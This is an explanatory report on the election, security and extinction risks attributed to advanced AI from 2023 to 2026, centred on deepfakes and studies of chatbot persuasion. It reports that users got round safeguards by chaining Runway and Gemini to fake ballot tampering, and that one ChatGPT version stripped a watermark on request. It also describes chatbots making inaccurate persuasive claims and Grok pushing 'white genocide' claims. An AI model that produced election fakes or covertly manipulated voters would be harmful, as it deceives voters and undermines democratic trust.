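# Catastrophic and Societal Risks Attributed to Advanced AI Since 2023: Elections, National Security, Child Safety and Extinction

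## What critics and governments warned of in 2023

In 2023, researchers, heads of AI companies and governments began to warn in public that the most capable artificial intelligence systems could cause large-scale damage. The harms they named included manipulated elections, threats to national security, harm to children, and human extinction. Other people, many of them also AI researchers, thought some of these fears were exaggerated. By December 2026, trials, elections, incidents and court cases had produced evidence on most of them.

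The systems in question are called frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but would not be today. This definition follows *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper from October 2023, which also describes how companies built such models. Developers first trained a model to predict the next word across millions or billions of documents, then trained it further on smaller, curated data to steer its behaviour. The model's skills came from this training rather than from explicit programming, and nobody could reliably predict which new skills a larger model would have. This is much of the reason GPT-4 set off the debate. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it in March 2023, only months after GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had scored below most human test-takers on calculus questions, while GPT-4 scored around the median.

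How a company releases a model also matters. People who use a hosted model such as GPT-4 send requests to the company's servers, where the company can watch for misuse and cut users off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights. Users can strip out the model's safety training, and the developer cannot take the release back, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) stressed. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human direction. The best-known agent of 2023 was AutoGPT, free software that prompted GPT-4 to plan a task and carry out the plan. Agents at the time often got stuck in loops.

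### From the pause letter to Bletchley

The first major public warning of the year was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter AI regulation, and its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The letter's signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had signed, and the number of signatories later passed 31,000. The letter does not mention weapons or children. Its signatories asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, whether they should automate away all jobs, and whether they should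 build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

All four harms came up on 16 May 2023, when a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, shows that the chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing remarks written by ChatGPT and read by a clone of his voice. Senator Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long queues at a Minnesota polling place, and the tweet it wrote directed voters to an invented address. Altman called the power of such models to persuade and manipulate "one of my areas of greatest concern". Marcus described a chatbot that had coached a user who claimed to be a 13-year-old girl in deceiving her parents so that she could travel with a 31-year-old man. Senator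 Lindsey Graham asked whether AI could let a drone choose its own target. Altman thought nobody should allow it, but he answered "Sure" when Graham pressed him on whether it could be done.

Blumenthal raised the question of extinction by quoting Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman replied in general terms that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many different ways.

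Two weeks later he signed a much blunter statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), of 30 May, presented a single sentence that called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, also signed, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's main rivals. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The sentence does not explain how AI would cause extinction, which probably helped so many people to agree on it. Some researchers objected that the danger was far-fetched, and others that talk of it distracted from present harms.

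The US government's first response dealt mostly with risks that testing could detect. Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, announced on 21 July that seven companies had accepted voluntary commitments, and eight more joined in September. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments. The companies promised to test whether new models could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hack computer systems, or copy themselves. They also promised ways for users to recognise AI-made audio and images. The testing promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same points came into force.

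Four days after Biden's announcement, Senator Richard Blumenthal held a second hearing, with Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. His *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders* groups the exchanges by theme. Russell worried that someone could feed a model everything a person had ever posted and have it write a disinformation campaign for that one reader. Blumenthal asked about a superhuman system that might "on its own" develop a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water. Bengio thought good regulation could cut the probability of such a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100", an estimate nobody could check. Amodei warned about biological weapons and called the growth of open models a "very dangerous path", because a developer who has released one no longer controls it.

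Britain then convened the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit is the most careful of the year's documents. It records disagreement at almost every point, describes catastrophic loss of control as "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", and states that it is not government policy. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration is vaguer than the discussion paper, probably because all of those governments had to accept it. It warns of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, but does not describe what a catastrophe would involve.

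| Document or event | Elections | National security | Children | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, letter, March | Propaganda; disruption of democracy | Not named | Not named | AI that replaces people; loss of control of civilisation |
| Senate Judiciary Committee, 16 May | Persuasion; false voting information | Drones that choose targets | Harmful chatbot advice | Altman's earlier remark |
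| Center for AI Safety, statement, 30 May | Not named | Nuclear war, as a comparison only | Not named | Named outright |
| White House, commitments, July | Not named; labels for AI-made media | Biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks | "Protecting children", without detail | Not named; tests for self-copying |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal, summary of 25 July | Deepfakes; targeted disinformation | Rivalry with China | Not named | "Rogue" superhuman AI |
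| UK government, discussion paper, October | Disinformation; lost trust in elections | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Exposure to high-risk material | Permanent loss of control |
| UK government, declaration, November | Disinformation, without mention of elections | Cybersecurity; biotechnology | Not named | "Catastrophic" harm; issues of control |

Child safety received the least attention. Apart from the May hearing, it came up only in a few phrases in the White House text and a few passing mentions in the British paper.

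### Critics and doubters

In this debate, "skeptic" can mean somewho distrusts AI and expects harm from it, or someone who doubts the predictions of harm. The British discussion paper uses the second sense when it reports that some researchers are "sceptical" that anyone can judge how plausible a hypothetical AI takeover is. Marcus is a skeptic in both senses. He told the senators that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to match people across most kinds of mental work, might be 50 years off despite the "media hype", and said in the same session that "Democracy itself is threatened."

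From here on, "critics" means people who warned in 2023 that advanced AI would cause serious harm, and "doubters" means people who thought a given warning was exaggerated. The labels apply to each warning separately, so the same person can be a critic on elections and a doubter on extinction.

### Four links from a model to damage

Most warnings about AI begin with something a model can do. That capability leads to harm only if someone who wants to misuse it has access to it, someone or something acts on it, and the damage survives society's defences. Those defences include spam filters, police, election officials and ordinary disbelief.

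Klobuchar's staff showed that ChatGPT would write a tweet sending voters to a fake polling place, and anyone with an account could have asked for it. They did not show that anybody would post such tweets in bulk, and Altman answered that OpenAI could detect a user who generated a lot of them. They also did not show that voters would believe the tweet and miss their chance to vote. Altman was fairly hopeful on this last point. He told the senators that people had soon learned that a picture might be Photoshopped, though he expected AI to be the same problem "on steroids".

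The chain also fits the fear of runaway AI, with the AI system itself as the third link. According to the UK government, an AI system could reduce human control only if it were disposed to do so, whether because of bad instructions or unintended goals, and capable enough to overcome countermeasures. To cause a catastrophe, it would also need some control over, for example, military or financial systems.

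A complete chain still leaves open how much of the damage AI is responsible for. People ran frauds and spread election lies long before 2023. Kapoor and colleagues made this the centre of their framework for open-weight models, which they built around marginal risk: the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. The same idea works for hosted models, and a simple formula captures most of it:

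**added harm = attempts × (chance of success with AI − chance of success without AI) × damage per success**

The difference in brackets is closely related to uplift, the measured improvement in what people achieve with AI compared with a control group without it. The two differ slightly because researchers measure uplift on a task they choose, and a better score on that task may not mean a better chance of doing damage.

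This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the formula. Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, each success costs the victim $50,000, and AI raises the success rate from 2% to 3%. The added harm is 1,000 × 0.01 × $50,000, or $500,000. Victims would have lost $1 million without AI, so attributing the full $1.5 million in losses to AI, as a headline might, would overstate the harm it added.

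This form of the formula holds the number of attempts fixed, but AI can also raise that number by making each attempt cheaper or letting less skilled people try. If attempts double to 2,000, the extra 1,000 would not have happened without AI, so they count at the full 3% success rate and add another $1.5 million. That brings the added harm to $2 million, four times the first answer. Even if AI did not change the success rate, doubling the attempts would add $1 million, where the simple formula gives zero. A trial that compares one group with AI and one without cannot measure this increase, because the researchers decide how many people try.

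Defences can offset some of the added harm. If the increase in fraud leads banks to recover half of every loss, the total falls to $1.5 million, only $500,000 more than in the world without AI. Defenders can also use AI, which could in principle reduce losses below what they would be without it.

Kapoor and colleagues set out a six-step framework. An analyst should specify the threat and who would carry it out, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, give evidence of what the model adds, assess how hard that addition would be to defend against, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They said these six were not enough on their own to show an increased risk, though being incomplete did not make them wrong. They also thought the arguments had been so bitter because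 different researchers had been examining different steps. For example, one could show that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another could reply that the internet already provides it.

They also applied the steps to two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws as of February 2024, assuming defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They judged it considerable for sexual images made of real people without their consent, because a modified open model let people with no editing skill make such images easily.

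How much risk a model adds depends on what it is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allow several comparisons, including with closed models already on the market and with older technology such as web search. An open model might add a lot of risk compared with web search but almost none compared with a hosted model whose safeguards users can easily get round. If each new model is compared only with last year's, the added risk could seem negligible every year while the total kept growing. The fairer comparison for judging the warnings of 2023 is with what people could do without this generation of AI.

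The framework's designers acknowledged that it cannot weigh a model's benefits against its risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of, and they left AI takeover out of their analysis. The formula also does not help much with extinction, because there is no record of past attempts from which to estimate a success rate and no way to agree on a figure for the damage. Critics and doubters therefore argue mainly about whether the probability of extinction is more than negligible.

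## Fake images, voices and videos in election campaigns

Much of the worry about elections in 2023 concerned deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos, made or altered with AI, that show real people saying or doing things they did not. Blumenthal's cloned voice at the Senate hearing in May was a harmless example. A deepfake changes an election only if voters come across it, enough of them believe it, and the belief changes whom they vote for or whether they vote. By late 2026 almost anyone could make a convincing fake, and American campaigns were paying to put AI-made scenes on television, but there was much less evidence that any of this had changed votes.

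### Slovakia, September 2023

The most cited case in 2023 was Slovakia's parliamentary election on 30 September. Two days before the vote, an audio recording began to circulate in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said the conversation never happened, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. The recording came out as Slovakia's pre-election silence began, which limited how Šimečka and the press could respond. Smer, whose leader Robert Fico had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won with about 23% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18%. Commentators abroad began to describe the election as perhaps the first that a deepfake had swung.

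People certainly heard the recording, but its effect on them is disputed. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024) that the popular account left out most of what made Slovak voters receptive to pro-Russian disinformation and paid too little attention to the politicians who spread such material themselves.

The popular account also rests partly on a misreading of exit polls. Two exit polls on election night put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead, which made Fico's win look like a sudden reversal. But exit pollsters question people who have just voted, and these people voted after the recording came out, so the polls should have reflected any effect it had on their votes.

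Smer finished almost 150,000 votes ahead of Progressive Slovakia. For the recording to have decided who came first, it would have had to keep about that many Progressive Slovakia supporters at home, or move about half as many to Smer. Nobody has produced evidence of an effect that large. A smaller effect is quite possible, but there is probably no way to measure it now.

In October 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier published the best-known early reply to such fears, *Misinformation Reloaded?* They argued that a shortage of false material had never limited misinformation, since the internet already offered far more of it than anyone read. In their view, the minority who consumed a lot of it sought it out because it suited their politics or their distrust of institutions, and most other people saw hardly any. They therefore expected that if AI multiplied the supply, most of the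 extra would go unseen. They also doubted that more realistic fakes would matter much, since people could already edit photographs and many successful falsehoods had never looked realistic.

This argument works well against the fear of a flood of AI-written propaganda. It applies less well to the Slovak recording, a single fake released just before the vote that reached people who had not gone looking for it. Propagandists can also get around the problem of distribution by paying for it.

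### The elections of 2024

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. State investigators estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording from a magician, who said making it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, won easily on write-in votes. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, fined Kramer $6 million, but in 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

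The fake call cost almost nothing to make and was easy to spread, but there is no sign that it affected the election result.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, looked for such cases more systematically. They confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election of July 2024, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. According to VICE, they found almost no evidence that AI had affected the elections. The counts are low for contests with tens of millions of voters, although counting viral posts misses fakes that spread through private messaging groups.

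Sayash Kapoor, who helped design the marginal-risk framework, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from 2024 that the magazine Wired had collected. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some were satire, and in others candidates used AI to translate their own speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that people could have made something similar to the deceptive half without AI at modest cost, for example by hiring an impersonator. They considered the marginal risk small because ordinary editing and false captions could already mislead people.

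Those who warned about AI fakes in 2023 can also argue that their warnings worked. Technology and policy experts told PolitiFact that safeguards and new laws had limited the harm. For instance, Meta required advertisers to disclose AI in political ads, and TikTok began to label some AI-made content automatically. Both explanations predict a quiet 2024, so the quiet alone does not show which is right. They predict different outcomes once campaigns stop holding back.

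### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

US campaigns spent far more on AI-generated ads in 2026 than in the 2024 cycle, when the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, found less than $50,000 in such spending. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) tracked the increase before the midterm elections, from 33 ads and about $20 million in spending by May to 164 ads and just under $80 million by 4 September. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reported 220 ads in 34 states by mid-October. After the vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported the final total of $187 million.

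The researchers identify the ads by searching for disclaimers, following news reports, and watching for AI visuals in the advertising they already track. They use estimates of spending on each ad from AdImpact, an advertising-data firm. They call the result an undercount because federal law doesn't require campaigns to disclose AI use. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, explained in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that they catch obvious deepfakes but miss subtler uses. One obvious deepfake, in an ad from the Maine governor's race, showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

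The totals can also make the problem look bigger than it is. Rogelberg (2026) pointed out in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that they cover the full spending on any ad made partly with AI, including ads where AI only replaced stock footage of a handshake. So $187 million is not the amount campaigns spent on deceiving voters. It is also small compared with total campaign advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) put spending on US Senate races alone at nearly $500 million in the three weeks after Labor Day.

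By mid-October, Republican candidates and groups accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending, while Democrats had paid for 12% of the ads. Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican leaders' support for AI had made their voters more tolerant of such ads. Cost must have played a part too, since Republicans described AI ads as cheaper and easier to make than ordinary commercials, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). PolitiFact found that both parties had used the technology in the Texas primaries earlier in the year.

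The best-known deepfakes of the campaign also came from Texas and depicted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate. In the spring a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made videos mocking him. In one, a lifelike Talarico says that Jesus was "a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him. Days later the Senate Republicans' official account on X posted an AI-generated video of Talarico reading old tweets aloud. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general and Talarico's opponent, then ran an ad in which a fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and gives an invented monologue on God and gender.

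Talarico responded to the fakes in his own ads. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) described one in which Talarico walks through a warehouse of television sets playing the attacks, denies them one by one, and says he does not need AI because the truth about Paxton is bad enough. Another of his ads included the line "Made by humans, not AI." Democratic strategists were betting that voters would punish the deception.

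A poll cited by Shuham gives that bet some support. The AAPC Foundation, a non-profit linked to the trade association of American political consultants, surveyed 1,568 likely voters. About nine in ten called it "completely unacceptable" to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, whether or not the video disclosed the use of AI. But voters have said for decades that they dislike attack ads, and campaigns have kept running them.

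In an experiment that gives slightly better evidence, the same foundation added AI disclaimers to a mixture of real and fake videos and showed them to voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reported that viewers paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers but trusted them less and were less receptive to the message. Labels therefore seem to work as a defence, but wrongly labelling genuine footage could make people distrust it. Only 27% of the ads in Wesleyan's October count carried a label, although about 30 states had rules on AI in political advertising.

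The Talarico ads also complicate the 2023 assumption that voters must believe a fake is real for it to mislead them. A viewer could recognise the scene of Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon as AI and still come away thinking that he was a radical who disrespected scripture, much as a newspaper cartoon can damage a politician without anyone mistaking it for a photograph. Ridout told Rogelberg that voters who know an ad is AI may still absorb the false claim in it. Exposing fakes, the defence most people had in mind, therefore protects voters less than it might seem to.

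### What an election result can show

An election result doesn't show how much such an ad changed the vote, because there is no result without the ad to compare it with. A deepfake might have reduced the margin of a candidate who still won, or made no difference to one who lost.

The final tally in Texas cannot show how many votes a fake Talarico with a crayon changed, because many other things could have influenced the race. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Talarico and his allies had spent nearly $30 million on advertising since the May runoff, against less than $3 million from groups supporting Paxton. Donald Trump's political fund had just put in another $10 million for Paxton. Paxton had beaten a sitting senator, John Cornyn, for the nomination, and had years of legal trouble behind him, including indictments for securities fraud that never led to a conviction. In the three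 weeks after Labor Day, advertisers spent over $112 million on the race, most of it from outside groups.

As in Slovakia, the winning margin sets the minimum effect a fake would need to have had to decide the race. If a candidate loses by five points, a fake decided the race only if it moved the margin by at least that much. If the margin is a few hundred votes, almost any factor, such as the weather, could have decided the race.

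To measure an ad's effect, researchers have to show it to some people chosen at random and not to others. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck did this with conventional ads in 59 experiments on about 34,000 people during the 2016 US campaign, and found that an ad shifted vote choice by roughly 0.7 percentage points on average. Some later experiments found larger shifts after conversations with chatbots. AI-made ads would have to be far more persuasive than ordinary ones to change the outcome of any but the closest races.

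KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* covers a Utah Valley University study which found that deepfakes swayed opinion about as effectively as real media. This is a concern for elections because deepfakes can give campaigns equally persuasive footage of events that never happened. Still, a shift in opinion just after watching a video may fade before polling day, particularly once the other side has replied.

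### Chatbots as forgers and as fact-checkers

The most detailed recent evidence on how easily people can make fakes comes from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. Its researchers tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 and repeated some tests in October. Ahmed (2026), one of the researchers, described the results in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

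The safeguards mostly worked for text. The researchers gave six chatbots false claims from the social media feeds of election deniers. None endorsed the claims, even under pressure, though some made small factual mistakes. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but wrongly stated that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

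Every tool the researchers tried produced convincing false images, audio or video, including a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some tools refused only part of a request. Runway, a video and image generator, drew the requested scene of ballot tampering with ordinary letters in place of the ballots. The researchers then uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini, which replaced the letters with ballots when asked. One version of ChatGPT would make the fake memo only with a watermark reading "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" and refused to remove it, but the faster version removed it on request.

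By October, OpenAI had closed that gap, and ChatGPT answered the election-fraud prompts with cartoons, but two other tools had got worse. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. The uneven results are harder to excuse because the companies can evidently fix this when they choose to.

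The researchers also gave the fakes back to the chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, sometimes about images they had generated themselves. They did no better in a later test, run after a California law began requiring companies to offer free detection tools. These errors may matter more than the forgeries, because people who doubt a picture now often ask a chatbot about it. None of the tests was designed to show whether anyone would share the fake memo, or whether people could have made one just as well with a word processor.

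### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also do damage because voters who know that convincing fakes exist are more likely to believe a politician who dismisses true evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named what the politician gains the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, for instance, Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit, although thousands of people had seen the crowd.

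*The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, tested whether this tactic works in five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal from either a written report or a video, and some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. The false denial won back more support than silence or an apology when participants had read about the scandal, but it mostly failed when they had seen it on video.

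The liar's dividend exists, but in these experiments it had little to do with deepfakes, because people still trusted video. The data date from 2020 to 2022, before AI video became convincing or common. Voters who have since seen a fake Talarico on television may be more likely to dismiss a real recording as fake. The experiment needs to be repeated before anyone can assume that the result for video still holds.

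A broader worry is that people will stop believing anything. Ridout told Rogelberg that voters are tempted to conclude that they cannot know what is true, and Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought that AI was adding to an existing loss of faith in institutions, as Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reported. They may well be right, but trust in American institutions was falling long before 2023, and it would be very hard to tell how much of the decline AI caused.

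### Influence operations

Much of the fear in 2023 was about foreign governments running influence operations, which are organised attempts to shape public opinion by people who hide who they are. AI is useful for this mainly because it writes fluent text in any language at almost no cost.

Influence operations that use AI have usually struggled to find an audience. In August 2024 OpenAI shut down accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to write articles and comments about the US election, partly for websites posing as news outlets. Most of the operation's social media posts drew few or no likes, shares or comments, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would have predicted.

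The Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 did not have to build its own audience, because it could reach people through news outlets they already trusted. According to Ahmed, the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles, and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said that the articles "looked and felt and read authentic", so much so that legitimate outlets published them.

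This tactic had been used before. In July 2020 the Daily Beast exposed a network of at least 19 invented commentators who had placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications, mostly about Middle Eastern politics. The network had started in 2019, before language models could write a passable article, so people must have written the pieces. In 2026 ChatGPT probably saved labour and improved the English, which would let a small team run many more such operations at once. Editors can still easily check unknown contributors by telephoning them before publication, although voice cloning makes this check less reliable than it was in 2020.

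## Chatbots that try to change how people vote

The other main fear about elections in 2023 was that chatbots would change how people vote. A chatbot can answer each voter's own objections, while a deepfake or a planted article gives every voter the same message. One company can also run millions of chatbot conversations at once. This was presumably part of what worried Altman about models that persuade and manipulate.

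These chatbots can change an election result only if voters discuss politics with them, the discussions change voters' minds, and the change lasts until they vote. Experiments have shown fairly conclusively that such discussions can change minds, but there is much less evidence that many voters will have them.

### Experiments before three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) provides the best evidence on whether chatbots can change which candidate people support. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, the researchers randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference between the two candidates on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging three rounds of messages.

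*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger shift was roughly four times the effect of traditional ads tested in 2016 and 2020. Similar experiments on 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Perhaps Canadians and Poles had less settled opinions of their candidates than Americans had of Trump.

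Someone who moves from 95 to 91 in favour of Trump on this scale will still vote for him, so Lin and colleagues also asked people whom they would vote for that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump chatbot. In Canada the rises were 5 percentage points for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, and 7 for the Conservative, Pierre Poilievre. People stated these intentions minutes after the conversation, and nobody checked how they voted. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

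The chatbots persuaded people mainly by citing facts. When the researchers told the pro-Poilievre chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, its effect on vote choice fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. Some of their claims were wrong, though, and in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a companion study in *Science*, looked for the causes. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The average conversation moved participants' agreement with a policy statement by 9.4 points out of 100, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a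 200-word message it had written, and about two-fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

Making models larger or giving them personal information about voters increased their persuasiveness less than many people had expected. Russell had warned the Senate about models that knew a great deal about each voter. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while giving it personal information about the participant added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring messages to the reader, or from conversation. On conversation, though, the British study is probably the better guide because it was far larger.

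The training a model receives after it has learned to predict text made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a scoring model that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would shift a person's opinion most, and had the chatbot send that reply. This raised the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore do without the big AI companies' chatbots and avoid their safeguards.

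Of the eight strategies the researchers tried, telling the model to provide a lot of facts and evidence worked best. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from political psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across the whole study, an automated fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals rated 81% of the models' checkable claims accurate. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would move people by 16 points on average, and those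 initially opposed by 26 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

However, the false claims do not seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people any better. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, suspects that a chatbot pressed for more facts eventually runs out of true ones. If he is right, an accurate chatbot might be almost as persuasive as an inaccurate one, and fact-checking would be little defence against it.

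### Comparisons with campaign ads and champion debaters

Campaigns already have ways to persuade people, so the added risk depends on how much better chatbots are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 Americans and concluded that chatbots outperform campaign ads. The direct comparison with ads covered only four of the models and one issue, whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. A video ad of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3.

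On the other issue, a $15 minimum wage, a technical fault showed viewers a blank page instead of the ad. Chen and colleagues used a figure from one of their earlier experiments and adjusted it for differences between the participants, which gave 5.9 points for the ad against 13.6 for the chatbots. Their second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models without any ads. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8. The instruction to provide facts did not help overall, and it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11, so the best method from the British study may not work on every model.

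The immigration ad alone moved opinion almost 20 times as far as ordinary campaign ads moved vote choice in the 2016 experiments. People evidently change their answer to a narrow policy question much more easily than they change their vote, so these figures should not be read as swings in an election. The comparison between chatbots and ads is more useful. In the same setting, a chatbot had about one and a half times the effect of an ad, but it also took up more of the participant's time.

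Chatbots are also more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, tried to persuade strangers by text. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

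Much of this advantage came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. The advantage might therefore be much smaller by telephone or on the doorstep, where voters can take in only so many words a minute. The effects extend beyond survey answers, since the AI, again by text, raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

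### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have a persuasive conversation. Experts disagreed about whether the results therefore overstated or understated chatbots' influence in real life. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, thought they understated it. He pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* that people use chatbots continually in real life and may trust them more when they are built into familiar products. Rand, however, thought that getting people to talk to a political chatbot at all would be "a high bar to clear". Felix Simon, who had doubted the fears about misinformation in 2023, similarly argued in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that AI was unlikely to shift election results much in the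 near future.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the disagreement by studying what would happen if a company secretly told its chatbot to promote a political position. Something similar had happened, clumsily, in May 2025, when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about subjects such as baseball.

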